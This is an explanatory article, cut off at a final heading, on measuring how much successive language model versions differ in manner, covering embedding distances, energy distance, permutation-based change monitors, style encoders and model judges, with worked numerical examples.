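# Measuring persona distance between language model versions with embeddings, stylometry and model judges

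## What persona distance is and how a comparison is set up

Persona distance is any number meant to measure how much two versions of a language model differ in the manner of their responses, leaving aside what they know and can do. Interest in such numbers comes from users' common complaint that a model's character has changed after a developer replaces one version with another. Many users said this when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 2025. Researchers can check such a complaint by turning responses into vectors and measuring the distances between them, counting features of the text, or having another language model compare the responses.

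In an invented example, a user asks two versions of a model how to boil an egg until the yolk is firm. The older version answers, "Ten minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water." The newer one answers, "Great question! For a beautifully firm yolk, give your egg ten minutes in boiling water, then move it straight into cold water. Would you like a trick for peeling it?" The advice is the same, so both answers would get full marks on a benchmark that checks correctness. But the newer answer is three times as long, starts with a compliment and ends by offering another tip.

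*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring model personality, describes a real example with models from different developers. Every model explained the acronym HTTP correctly, but GPT-5.5 kept it short while the Claude and Mistral models used more bold type and emojis. People seem to notice differences that benchmarks leave out. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical users, and 86% had come across a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores would suggest.

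### Versions, personas and traits

A version is one released or saved state of a model, compared here with an earlier or later one from the same developer. Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the product name doesn't reliably identify the version. A response pair is two versions' responses to the same prompt, like the two egg answers.

A persona is the recurring manner of a model's responses, including tone, warmth, directness and habits of expression. Compliments in a third of several hundred responses would be part of a persona, whereas one chirpy answer could be an accident of sampling. A trait is one named dimension of persona on which responses can differ, such as "more formal" or "ends with a follow-up question".

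Findeis and colleagues define a personality trait as any characteristic of a model's responses that distinguishes them from other models' responses and that people do not commonly count as a capability. Writing style can be a trait, while coding skill counts as a capability. Traits are relative under this definition, so if every model ended every response with a question, that habit would not be a trait of any of them. The line between traits and capabilities is not always clear, since the toolkit's list of 40 traits includes "is more factually correct".

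*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "vibe" for nearly the same thing. A vibe is an axis along which two texts can differ, for example from formal to friendly, but people must be able to perceive the difference. A slight shift in how often a model writes "which" could count as a trait for Findeis and colleagues, but it would hardly count as a vibe. A persona distance does not show whether people notice the difference it measures, so this has to be tested separately.

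Both definitions depart from human personality testing. A questionnaire such as the Big Five Inventory asks people to rate statements about themselves and combines the ratings into scores for five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. Many researchers have given the same statements to language models. But *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) points out that psychologists wrote these scales for respondents with bodies, emotions and a continuous life history. The scales also have no items for verbosity, formatting or refusals. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarizes the earlier research as showing that models' answers are stable enough to score, but not that the scores mean what they would mean for a person.

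Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether questionnaire scores predict a model's behavior. They gave eight open-weight models a long and a short version of the Big Five questionnaire. Separately, they computed the probability each model assigned to a set of prewritten responses to real user queries. Human raters had already linked these responses to particular traits. Each method ranks the five traits for each model, and the researchers checked whether the rankings matched.

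Researchers usually compare two rankings with a rank correlation, most often Spearman's ρ, which uses only the order of the scores. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With five items, swapping two neighbors lowers it from 1 to 0.9. In the study by Song and colleagues, the two questionnaires agreed with each other at an average of 0.77, but agreed with the response probabilities at only 0.26 (long form) and 0.11 (short form). Each ranking covered only five traits, and single models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90, so the exact averages deserve little weight. The gap also appeared with a second set of questionnaires on values, though, where each ranking had ten items. Part of the explanation seems to be that the statements make it obvious what they test, and models then answer in the socially desirable direction. This is a good reason to measure persona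 from ordinary responses rather than from models' self-reports.

A model's responses also do not determine what happens inside it. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish functional similarity, the similarity of outputs, from representational similarity, the similarity of intermediate-layer activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two-layer linear networks can have the same outputs but different internal representations. Applying any invertible transformation to the first layer and undoing it in the second changes the representation but leaves every output the same. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found something similar in a working language model. After training on increasingly harmful medical advice, the model's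 internal readings moved steadily, but its answers hardly changed until 90% of the training data was harmful. When Kaplan switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the answers shifted too.

A behavioral score also doesn't settle whether two versions are the same entity, which depends on what the entity is and what makes it persist. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a criterion of psychological continuity for digital agents, modeled on a leading but disputed view of human identity. It notes that philosophers have considered the hardware, the weights and the conversation as candidates for what a digital mind belongs to. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the interlocutor is something bound to the memory thread of a conversation. On that view, even two chats with the same version involve two interlocutors, however small the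 persona distance between them.

### The common procedure

In nearly every comparison, researchers give both versions the same set of prompts, apply a measuring instrument to the responses, and report either a single score or one score per trait.

The persona distance between two model versions depends on the prompts used to measure it. Findeis and colleagues took 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models' responses, and filtered them by hand. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) used 10,000 prompts from 13 public benchmarks, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. A multiple-choice question leaves a model less room for warmth than a request for advice does, so the same two versions could look close on one set and far apart on the other.

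When collecting responses, everything except the version should stay the same: the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), the sampling settings and, as Kaplan's result suggests, whether the model reasons before answering. One response per prompt is weak evidence because a model's answers vary each time. The gap between two versions means little without a measure of the within-version spread, which is how far apart one version's repeated responses to the same prompt are. Kaplan's remedy is a null test, in which two independent samples from the same version go through the whole procedure. The difference between them should be zero, so any difference the procedure reports is noise.

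A single score is easy to report, but it can hide changes in individual traits. In an early run, Kaplan tested seven dimensions, and the overall score did not move although two of them shifted clearly. Those dimensions concerned safety, such as whether a model accepts being shut down, but averaging can hide changes in manner too. If a new version becomes much warmer but stays the same on thirty-nine other traits, the mean over all forty will barely change. A profile, which reports each trait separately, avoids this but gives forty chances to mistake noise for a change.

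### Three instruments

The embedding approach uses an encoder, a model that turns a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Qiao and colleagues mainly used an encoder that produces 4,096 numbers per response. One can treat each response's embedding as a point in space and measure the distance between points. Because of how the encoder is trained, texts with similar content or use tend to be close together.

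Two common measures of the distance between vectors are Euclidean distance and cosine distance. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between the two points. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it doesn't depend on their lengths. It is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The two measures can rank pairs differently. For example, the points (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in a straight line but have cosine distance 0, because they lie in the same direction from the origin. The points (3, 4) and (4, 3) are only about 1.4 apart but have cosine distance 0.04. If all vectors are first scaled to length 1, both measures rank pairs in the same order.

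Scholars were using stylometry to work out who wrote disputed texts long before language models existed. A stylometric feature is a countable property of a text, such as the rate of a common word, the average sentence length or the number of headings. Researchers can compare these features directly or train a classifier, a program that learns to predict from them which of the two versions produced a response. If the classifier does no better than chance on new responses, those features do not distinguish the versions. Anyone can check a count by hand, which is an advantage over an embedding, but someone has to decide what to count.

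A model judge is a language model that researchers instruct to score or compare responses. Given the two egg answers and the trait "friendlier", it would presumably choose the newer one. *VibeCheck* converts the judges' verdicts on each response pair to 1, 0 or −1 and averages them over all pairs to get the trait's score. *Feedback Forensics* computes a related score, called strength, which also runs from −1 to 1. A judge can handle traits that nobody knows how to count, such as humor, but researchers need to check its verdicts against those of other judges or people.

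Raw percentages are misleading for that check, because two judges who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each picks each answer. Suppose two judges compare 100 response pairs and agree on 80. If each picks the newer version 60 times, they would agree on 52 by chance, and kappa is 0.58. If each picks the newer version 90 times, they would agree on 82 by chance, and kappa is −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than chance predicts. Dunlap and colleagues drop any vibe on which their two judges have a kappa below 0.2.

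### Reading a score

A distance has a size but no direction, so it is the same whichever version comes first and does not show whether the newer one is warmer or colder. Trait scores do have a direction, but only along the traits chosen for testing. Distances between successive versions do not necessarily add up. If each of two updates moves a model by 5 units, the last version may be anywhere from 0 to 10 units from the first, since the second update may have undone the first. Qiao and colleagues add that the distance alone does not identify which changes in data, training or decoding produced it.

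A detectable change may also be small. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that samples responses to fixed prompts at intervals and tests whether their distribution has shifted. It pools the embedded responses from two dates and splits them at random many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that yield a distance at least as large as the distance between the two dates' responses. A tiny p-value is strong evidence of some change, but with enough responses even a trivial change will produce one. Kaplan asks how large a shift could have gone undetected when the test finds nothing. A statistical test also can't determine how much change matters. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioral shift by a threshold that depends on the metric and the application.

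A win rate is a poor measure of persona distance because a model can show more of a trait without being better. Dunlap and colleagues call a vibe "differentiating" if one model consistently ranks higher on it and "user-aligned" if it helps predict which response people prefer. For example, frequent use of the letter "e" might separate two models but is unlikely to predict anyone's preference. Preferences can also vary from person to person even when the trait difference stays the same. Itzhak and colleagues had model judges compare GPT-5.1 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B on coding problems from the point of view of different users. On the same unaltered prompts, one model's win rate was 3% when the judges took a beginner's view and 91% when they took an advanced programmer's. These users were simulated, and real ones may be less extreme.

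Finally, a judge can work pairwise, deciding which of two responses shows more of a trait or is better, or pointwise, rating a single response on a fixed scale. Findeis and colleagues chose pairs because it is often easier to say which response is friendlier than to keep a friendliness scale consistent across hundreds of responses. *PersEvalBench* (2026) compares the two methods on a related task, judging how appropriately a response uses a person's history. Across 403 matched pairs of a right and a flawed response, pointwise scores from 1 to 5 were higher for the right one in 63.0% of cases and tied in 35.9%. Pairwise comparison picked the right one 89.0% of the time. Frequent pointwise ties would be a serious problem when comparing successive versions, which may well differ by less than a full point.

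Studies disagree, however, on whether judges should compare responses in pairs or score each one separately. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that a single judge's leanings for or against particular models limit the reliability of pointwise scores however many prompts one adds, and that this problem almost vanishes with pairs. But a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first than when it came second, which is why careful studies run each pair in both orders. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recommend nearly the opposite. When they planted features that appeal to a judge without improving the response, pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in only 9%. Both studies concern quality, where being swayed by such a feature is an error. With traits, it is less clear what counts as an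 error, because the feature may itself be part of the persona. For example, a judge looking for the warmer response may pick the longer one, and the newer version may really be both warmer and longer.

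## Distance between responses in embedding space

Researchers calculate persona distance from embeddings by encoding both versions' responses as vectors, measuring the distance between the two vectors for each prompt, and averaging over the prompts. They don't have to choose which traits to look for in advance, so the method can detect unexpected changes. But it combines changes in manner and content into a single number, which is usually above zero even when nothing has changed.

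### Mean per-prompt distance

Suppose there are $N$ prompts, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the embeddings of the responses that versions A and B give to prompt $i$. The mean per-prompt distance is

$$D_{A,B} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert a_i - b_i \rVert$$

If three response pairs lie 2, 0 and 7 apart, the distance between the versions is the mean, 3. The distance is zero only if the encoder gives both versions' responses the same vector on every prompt. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure, but with cosine distances, to compare 68 models from 12 providers.

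Qiao and colleagues used the Euclidean form to map 32 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. Each model answered all 10,000 benchmark prompts once. The encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and the researchers averaged these into one vector per response, ignoring anything after the first 1,024 tokens. They did not scale the vectors to length 1, so the distances have no natural unit. The largest distance between two models was 111.8.

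For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbor came from the same family. Random neighbors would give about 5 such matches, so the distances carry some information about who made a model. GPT-2, from 2019, was the main outlier, with an average distance of 88.5 from the other models.

Qiao and colleagues measured cumulative drift, the distance from a family's first model, and step drift, the distance from one release to the next. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was much larger than every later one. Steps between releases from 2024 to 2026 were smaller and roughly similar across families.

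However, these steps can include a change of size, product line or reasoning mode, which is not quite what a user means by a new version. The list of Claude models goes from Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode to the smaller Haiku 4.5, and the Llama list goes from a model with 8 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. Comparing one Sonnet with the next would be closer to what a user means.

### Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy and token-level comparison

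Qiao and colleagues also tried other ways of turning the same responses into distances. One method takes the 10,000 per-prompt distances for each pair of models and, instead of averaging them, records the pair's position along the direction in which these sets of distances vary most. This method gave 17 same-family nearest neighbors, compared with 21 for the mean distance, and the two methods ranked the pairs similarly (Spearman's ρ of 0.92).

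The Gromov-Wasserstein discrepancy makes a bigger departure, since it doesn't need matching prompts. It is like laying one unlabeled map over another using only the distances between towns. For each model, one first makes a table $C$ of the cosine distances among its own responses. Then one looks for the matching $\pi$ between the two sets of responses that makes the two tables agree as well as possible:

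$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{a,b,c,d} \left(C_A[a,b] - C_B[c,d]\right)^2 \pi_{ac}\,\pi_{bd}$$

Here $\pi_{ac}$ is the weight that matches response $a$ of model A to response $c$ of model B. Suppose the pairwise distances among A's answers to three prompts are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and those among B's are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Reordering B's answers makes the two tables of distances identical, so the discrepancy is zero, even though B may have answered all three prompts completely differently from A. Rotating all of a model's vectors together also leaves the discrepancy unchanged, because it preserves the distances among them.

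With this measure, only 14 of the 32 models had a nearest neighbor from their own family, and the rank correlation with the mean distance fell to 0.77. Gemini 3.1 Pro's nearest neighbor, for example, was Qwen3.7-Max. Qiao and colleagues used only 256 of the prompts to keep the computation manageable. The measure seems a poor choice for comparing successive versions, because researchers can give both versions the same prompts and the measure discards that useful pairing. It might help where only logs from different conversations exist, but then a change in what users ask could look like a change in the model.

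Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two sets of vectors through a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Qiao and colleagues kept the prompts paired but treated each response as a set of token vectors instead of averaging them. Their kernel was

$$k(u,v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-v\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on $\sigma$. For responses with token vectors $x$ and $y$, the squared discrepancy is

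$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg} k(x,x') + \operatorname{avg} k(y,y') - 2\operatorname{avg} k(x,y)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each response, and the third is the similarity between them. If each response is a single token, the expression reduces to $2(1-k(x,y))$, which is 0 for identical vectors and approaches 2 for very distant ones. In principle, comparing token vectors can distinguish responses that have the same average vector. For example, a response that is half gushing and half clinical could have the same average as one that is mildly warm throughout.

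Using token-level distances instead of mean distances made little difference. The two had a rank correlation of 0.98, and 28 of the 32 models kept the same nearest neighbor. Both methods used the same responses and the same encoder, so their agreement is weaker support than it may look.

Changing the encoder is a better check. Qiao and colleagues encoded all 320,000 responses again with three other encoders, the smallest about 1/73 the size of the original. The new distances had rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.93 with the original ones, and 19 to 22 models had a nearest neighbor from the same family. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-72B were the two outliers with all four encoders. These outliers alone can't explain the high correlations. They are in 61 of the 496 pairs, and if all the encoders had in common was that those 61 pairs were the most distant, the correlation would be about 0.3.

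The four encoders agree on the ranking of pairs, so the ranking is not specific to one encoder. The sizes of the distances do depend on the encoder, so a distance of 7 in one study can't be compared with a distance of 7 in a study with a different encoder. The four encoders could also agree because they all respond mainly to content, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of a difference in persona.

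### The closest pair

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini were the closest two models on the map, about 6.8 apart. Qiao and colleagues date the first to November 2022 and the second to April 2025. If this distance measured persona, OpenAI's small model of 2025 would have nearly the same manner as the original ChatGPT model, and the two would be more alike than any two neighboring Claude or Gemini releases.

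I'd be wary of that reading even without knowing the models, because of the prompts.

More than six in ten prompts came from four multiple-choice tests and three sets of questions with short factual answers. Two models that give the same short reply, such as "B" or "Paris", are at distance zero on that prompt. The pair may share little more than a way of answering test questions and many of the same answers. Qiao and colleagues do not break the distance down by prompt type, so this explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test by repeating the comparison on conversational prompts.

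The mean distance could also depend on how much each model's answers vary. Two models that each give nearly the same answer every time will tend to have a smaller mean distance between them than two whose answers vary a lot, even if the typical manners in each pair differ by the same amount.

### The distance between identical versions

If a developer renames a model version without changing it, responses from the "old" and "new" models will still differ because of sampling.

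Suppose each embedding is a single number, and version A's answers to a prompt are embedded as 0 or 2 with equal probability. Two independent answers from A match half the time and are 2 apart half the time, so the mean distance between A and an identical version is 1. If version B's answers are embedded as 1 or 3 with equal probability, the four equally likely pairs of answers from A and B are 1, 3, 1 and 1 apart, for a mean distance of 1.5. Two thirds of that distance would appear even if the two versions were identical.

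More responses do not solve the problem. With a million answers from each twin, the estimate would settle very precisely on 1. Qiao and colleagues express the general point as a bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert \le \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert + \omega_A + \omega_B$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the embeddings of random responses from the two versions to the same prompt, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the versions' average embeddings. Each $\omega$ is the spread within a version, measured as the average distance of its responses from their own average. The spread terms can make the distance between versions large even when the two averages are equal.

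Real models behave much like the toy ones. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) sampled 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average cosine distance between two responses by the same model to the same prompt was 0.197, with individual models' averages ranging from 0.134 to 0.273. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.159 to 0.388, so responses from some pairs were closer together than a typical model's own responses.

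Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found a similar overlap with 18 models and 30 responses per prompt. The average distance was 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, so sampling alone would produce more than half of the second figure. For responses drawn at random from all prompts and models, the distance was 0.895. To put different metrics on one scale, they use these three averages to compute a normalized similarity:

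$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

$N$ is 1 if two models are as close to each other as each is to itself, and 0 if they are as far apart as random responses. For embeddings, $N$ was 0.905. This is weak evidence that the models are nearly identical, because the random responses mostly answer different questions, and almost any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar by comparison.

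Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticize earlier work on whether models all give the same answers because responses to the same prompt have similar embeddings even when they express different ideas. The median cosine similarity between such responses was 0.70 to 0.72, or a distance of about 0.3, compared with a distance of about 0.9 for responses to unrelated prompts. Much of the scale from 0 to 1 therefore reflects differences in what the prompt asked, so a persona distance of 0.15, which may look small on that scale, is better judged against a null test like Kaplan's.

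Within-version spread can also distort trends. Both Qiao and colleagues and Patel and colleagues found that models from different developers have moved closer together over the years. In the second study, the average distance on everyday open-ended prompts fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both studies used one response per model and prompt, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Qiu and colleagues found that models became more repetitive between 2024 and 2026. The distance within a model changed significantly on 22 text metrics and fell on 17 of them. If spread in embedding space has also shrunk, some of the apparent convergence may come from each model varying less, even if their typical responses are as far apart as before. The same could happen with two successive versions from one developer.

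### Energy distance

Energy distance deals with the problem by subtracting the spread within each set:

$$\mathcal{E}(A,B) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

$X$ and $X'$ are the embeddings of two independent responses from version A, and $Y$ and $Y'$ come from version B. For A and its identical twin, all three averages are 1, so the energy distance is $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. For A and the version that answers 1 or 3, it is $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$. A third comparison, with a version that always answers 1, shows what else the formula adds:

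| Answers of the version compared with A | Mean distance | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 2 (identical to A) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean distance from A is the same for the version that always answers 1 as for an unchanged version. Comparing average answers doesn't separate them either, since both averages are 1, but energy distance does. In terms of persona, A might be effusive in half its responses and curt in the other half, while the other version is always mildly friendly. A regular user could well notice that difference.

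Baringhaus and Franz proved in 2004 that the energy distance is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, according to *On High-Dimensional Change-Point Detection Based on Pairwise Distances* (2025). Here the distributions are of each version's embeddings, so two versions that differ only in something the encoder ignores have an energy distance of zero.

In one dimension, the energy distance also equals twice the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of an answer at or below each value. *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* (2026) gives this formula but uses "energy distance" for the square root of its result. For A and the version that answers 1 or 3, the functions differ by 0.5 between 0 and 1 and again between 2 and 3, so the energy distance is $2(0.25 + 0.25) = 1$, as before.

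If the formula uses squared Euclidean distances, the last row of the table gives $2 - 2 - 0 = 0$, and the difference disappears. Cosine distance has the same defect because, for vectors of length 1, it is half the squared Euclidean distance. With cosine distances, the formula therefore compares only the two versions' average embeddings.

Energy distance and MMD both compare items across two sets and correct for the variation within each set. Energy distance uses distances, and MMD uses similarities given by a kernel. *Laplacian U-Processes for Multiple Change-Point Detection in Dependent Text Networks* (2026) cites a 2013 result that the two are equivalent when the kernel matches the distance. The variation they correct for depends on which sets are compared. Qiao and colleagues applied MMD to the tokens of two single responses, so it subtracted the variety of tokens within each response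 but not the spread among responses from the same version. MMD would still have measured a difference between two different responses from the same version.

To subtract that spread, researchers need at least two responses per version to each prompt, and preferably many more. Suppose A and its twin each answer 0 once and 2 once. The average distance between the versions' answers is 1, but the two answers within each version are 2 apart, so the estimate is $2 \times 1 - 2 - 2 = -2$, while the true value is 0. Such errors shrink as researchers add responses and average over prompts. Leshin and colleagues point out that slightly negative estimates are normal when two sets come from the same source.

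### Detecting a change

An estimated energy distance above zero could be due to chance, so researchers usually check it with a permutation test, which compares it with the distances between random splits of the responses. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) uses a permutation test with a different distance. It measures how far the distribution of similarities within one set of responses is from the distribution of similarities between two sets.

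One of their experiments applied such a test to a deliberate change of manner. They asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a healthcare question, then asked it again with an instruction to play a role. Four roles were medical, such as doctor and nurse, and should have made little difference. The other four were comedian, child, robot from the future and academic conference reviewer. Across the two models, the test found a significant change in none of the eight medical cases and in five of the eight others. It therefore gave no false alarms but missed some role changes that one would expect to be obvious. A comedian may also give different medical advice from a doctor, so the five significant results do not show that the test responded to manner alone.

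When Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and swapped the model, only two of the models they tried differed significantly from GPT-4. Probably the others also differed, but there were too few samples to detect it.

Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, sends the model 800 short requests at each check, repeating every prompt several times. According to the conference version of the paper, it removes any visible reasoning from each response and embeds only the first token of what remains. It then computes an energy distance for each prompt and tests the sum. The system uses a method that stays valid under repeated testing to combine the evidence from successive checks, and reports a change once the combined evidence passes a threshold.

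The first token of a response can show a difference in persona. For the egg question, the older version's answer would start with "Ten", and the newer version's with "Great", the start of its opening compliment. But if an update only added an offer of further help at the end, the first tokens might not change.

Leshin and colleagues tested the system on models they ran themselves, making one change at a time. It detected an upgrade from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B at the next hourly check. It was just as quick to detect a switch to a different model family, a change of inference software (the program that runs the model) and quantization, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory. Only a small reduction in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, took longer to detect, needing 18 checks. The system raised no false alarms.

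That is an impressive record for detecting change, but it also shows that a detected change is not evidence of a new persona. Quantization and new software can shift the probabilities of some first words without making the model warmer, blunter or more talkative. The method flags these shifts in the same way as a change in persona.

The hosting company can also affect the distance. When Leshin and colleagues monitored several companies' copies of the same Kimi K2 model in November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's copy triggered an alarm, while the copy run by the model's developer, Moonshot, remained stable. Anyone comparing two versions should therefore get both from the same host, because otherwise a difference between hosts may account for part of the distance.

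In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put election questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and measured how far each response lay from that model's average response to the same question. The distance for GPT-4o jumped in early October, when the model behind that name changed from the May version to the August one. Distances also varied from day to day for no known reason, even though the researchers had set the temperature to 0, which should remove most of the randomness.

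Another jump came on September 3. Before it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to forecast vote shares by saying that it was "not possible to accurately predict" them. Afterwards, a typical answer began "I apologize, but I cannot predict future election results". The substance is almost the same, but the new apology is the kind of change in manner that a persona distance should detect. Cen and colleagues did not identify a cause. Several Claude and GPT models shifted on the same day, which would be a strange coincidence if each developer had updated its models independently, so something in the way the researchers sent their questions may have changed instead.

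## Separating style from subject and length in embeddings

General-purpose encoders group texts by meaning, so that a search finds the right document whether its wording is stiff or chatty. If a model starts to apologize before an otherwise unchanged refusal, the embedding may therefore barely change. Measuring persona requires an encoder that is sensitive to style and mostly insensitive to subject.

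Suppose a user complains that a sourdough loaf came out flat. Version A answers, "Your dough needed longer. Let it rise for four more hours next time." Version B answers, "Ah, so close! Give your dough four more hours to rise next time." Version C answers, "Your starter was too weak. Feed it twice a day for a week." A general-purpose encoder would probably put A closer to B because they give the same advice, but a persona distance should put A closer to C because both are blunt. Giving every version the same prompts keeps the topic constant, but the versions can still differ in what they say about it.

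### What general-purpose encoders pick up

For *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write pairs of sentences with the same content, where only one sentence in each pair showed a given style feature, such as a polite tone or humor. A general-purpose encoder gave the two sentences in a pair an average cosine similarity of 0.88, or a distance of only 0.12. The researchers wanted a high similarity because they were checking that the content matched, but the result also suggests that such an encoder could understate differences in persona that appear mainly in style.

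*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) tested 40 ways of representing text on 96 style datasets, many of them about telling authors apart. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the main encoder in the study by Qiao and colleagues, scored 34.7 out of 100. Counting function words such as "the" and "you" scored 36.5, and the best style encoder scored 50.8. On one group of tasks, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked a pair of texts with the same style label above a pair with different labels only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two of the benchmark's three authors had helped build style encoders that it ranks, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

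General-purpose encoders still carry some information about style. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) used GPT-4o and two other models to rewrite 96 texts about the same bus journey in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. The three sets of rewrites overlapped only partly in embedding space despite their shared subject, so a large change in style can also increase an ordinary embedding distance.

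### Training an encoder on style

Developers usually train style encoders on triplets: an anchor text $a$, a "positive" text $p$ in the same style and a "negative" text $n$ in a different one. A common training objective penalizes the encoder $f$ by

$$L = \max\left(0,\ \lVert f(a)-f(p)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(a)-f(n)\rVert^2 + \alpha\right)$$

The penalty is zero once the negative's squared distance from the anchor exceeds the positive's by at least the margin $\alpha$. With a margin of 0.1 and squared distances of 0.30 to the positive and 0.35 to the negative, the penalty is 0.05. If training pushes the negative out to 0.45, the penalty falls to zero. If positives also share a subject with the anchor more often than negatives do, the encoder can lower the penalty by learning the subject.

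LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations), from 2021, uses authorship as a stand-in for style. It is trained to place texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. The training doesn't hold subject constant, so LUAR could learn to recognize someone who always posts about cars by topic alone. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) tested this by retraining LUAR on text with all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs masked. This removed nearly half the words, but the encoder became only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author, so it can't have depended mainly on subject.

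Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, controlled for subject by taking each negative example from a different author in the same Reddit conversation as the anchor. They trained on 210,000 such triplets. This does not remove every content cue. They point out that if one text in a conversation contains "my husband" and another contains "my wife", the two probably have different authors, whatever their style.

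They also devised a hard test, STEL-or-Content. The encoder gets an anchor sentence and two candidates, one with the anchor's style but different content, and one that paraphrases the anchor in a different style. It passes if it places the candidate with the same style closer to the anchor. Random guessing would score 0.5, so a score near zero means content nearly always outweighs style. RoBERTa, the language model they started from, scored 0.05. Training with random negatives raised this to 0.24, and training with negatives from the same conversation to 0.42.

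Patel, Zhu and colleagues went further and used their GPT-4 sentences, which cover 40 style features, as training data. The anchor and the positive share a feature but have different content, and in half the triplets the negative is a paraphrase of the anchor without the feature. Their main encoder, which shares the paper's name, learned from these triplets and from Wegmann and colleagues' Reddit data. They compared the encoders on five features:

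| Encoder | How training controls for subject | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | no style training | 0.05 |
| LUAR | no control | 0.03 |
| Wegmann and colleagues | negative from the same conversation | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | as above, plus paraphrases as negatives | 0.29 |

The encoder by Wegmann and colleagues scores lower here than in their own paper, mainly because the two averages weight the features differently. Their average gave most weight to formality and complexity, which had the most test items, while the average here counts all five features equally. In both papers, the encoder scored about 0.7 on formality and below 0.05 on contractions (such as "don't" for "do not").

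So even the best of these encoders usually places a paraphrase closer to the anchor than a sentence in the same style. The test is deliberately hard, because a paraphrase shares many words with the anchor. It also uses single sentences, whereas Wang and colleagues gave LUAR 16 posts by an author at a time, reasoning that style only shows over a longer stretch of text. Someone comparing model versions could likewise encode each version's responses in batches, with the same prompts in each version's batch.

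Style distance can also differ from persona distance. When Wegmann and colleagues sorted texts into seven clusters by their style embeddings, 90% of the texts in one cluster used a form of apostrophe that hardly appeared in the others. An update that switched a model from straight to curly apostrophes might therefore produce a sizable style distance, even though no user would notice the change. StyleDistance may be less sensitive to changes in warmth, which is not among its 40 features, although politeness and positive sentiment are. When Patel, Zhu and colleagues trained a version of StyleDistance without the tested features or any related to them, the score on the hard test fell from 0.31 to 0.18.

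### Style encoders on model-written text

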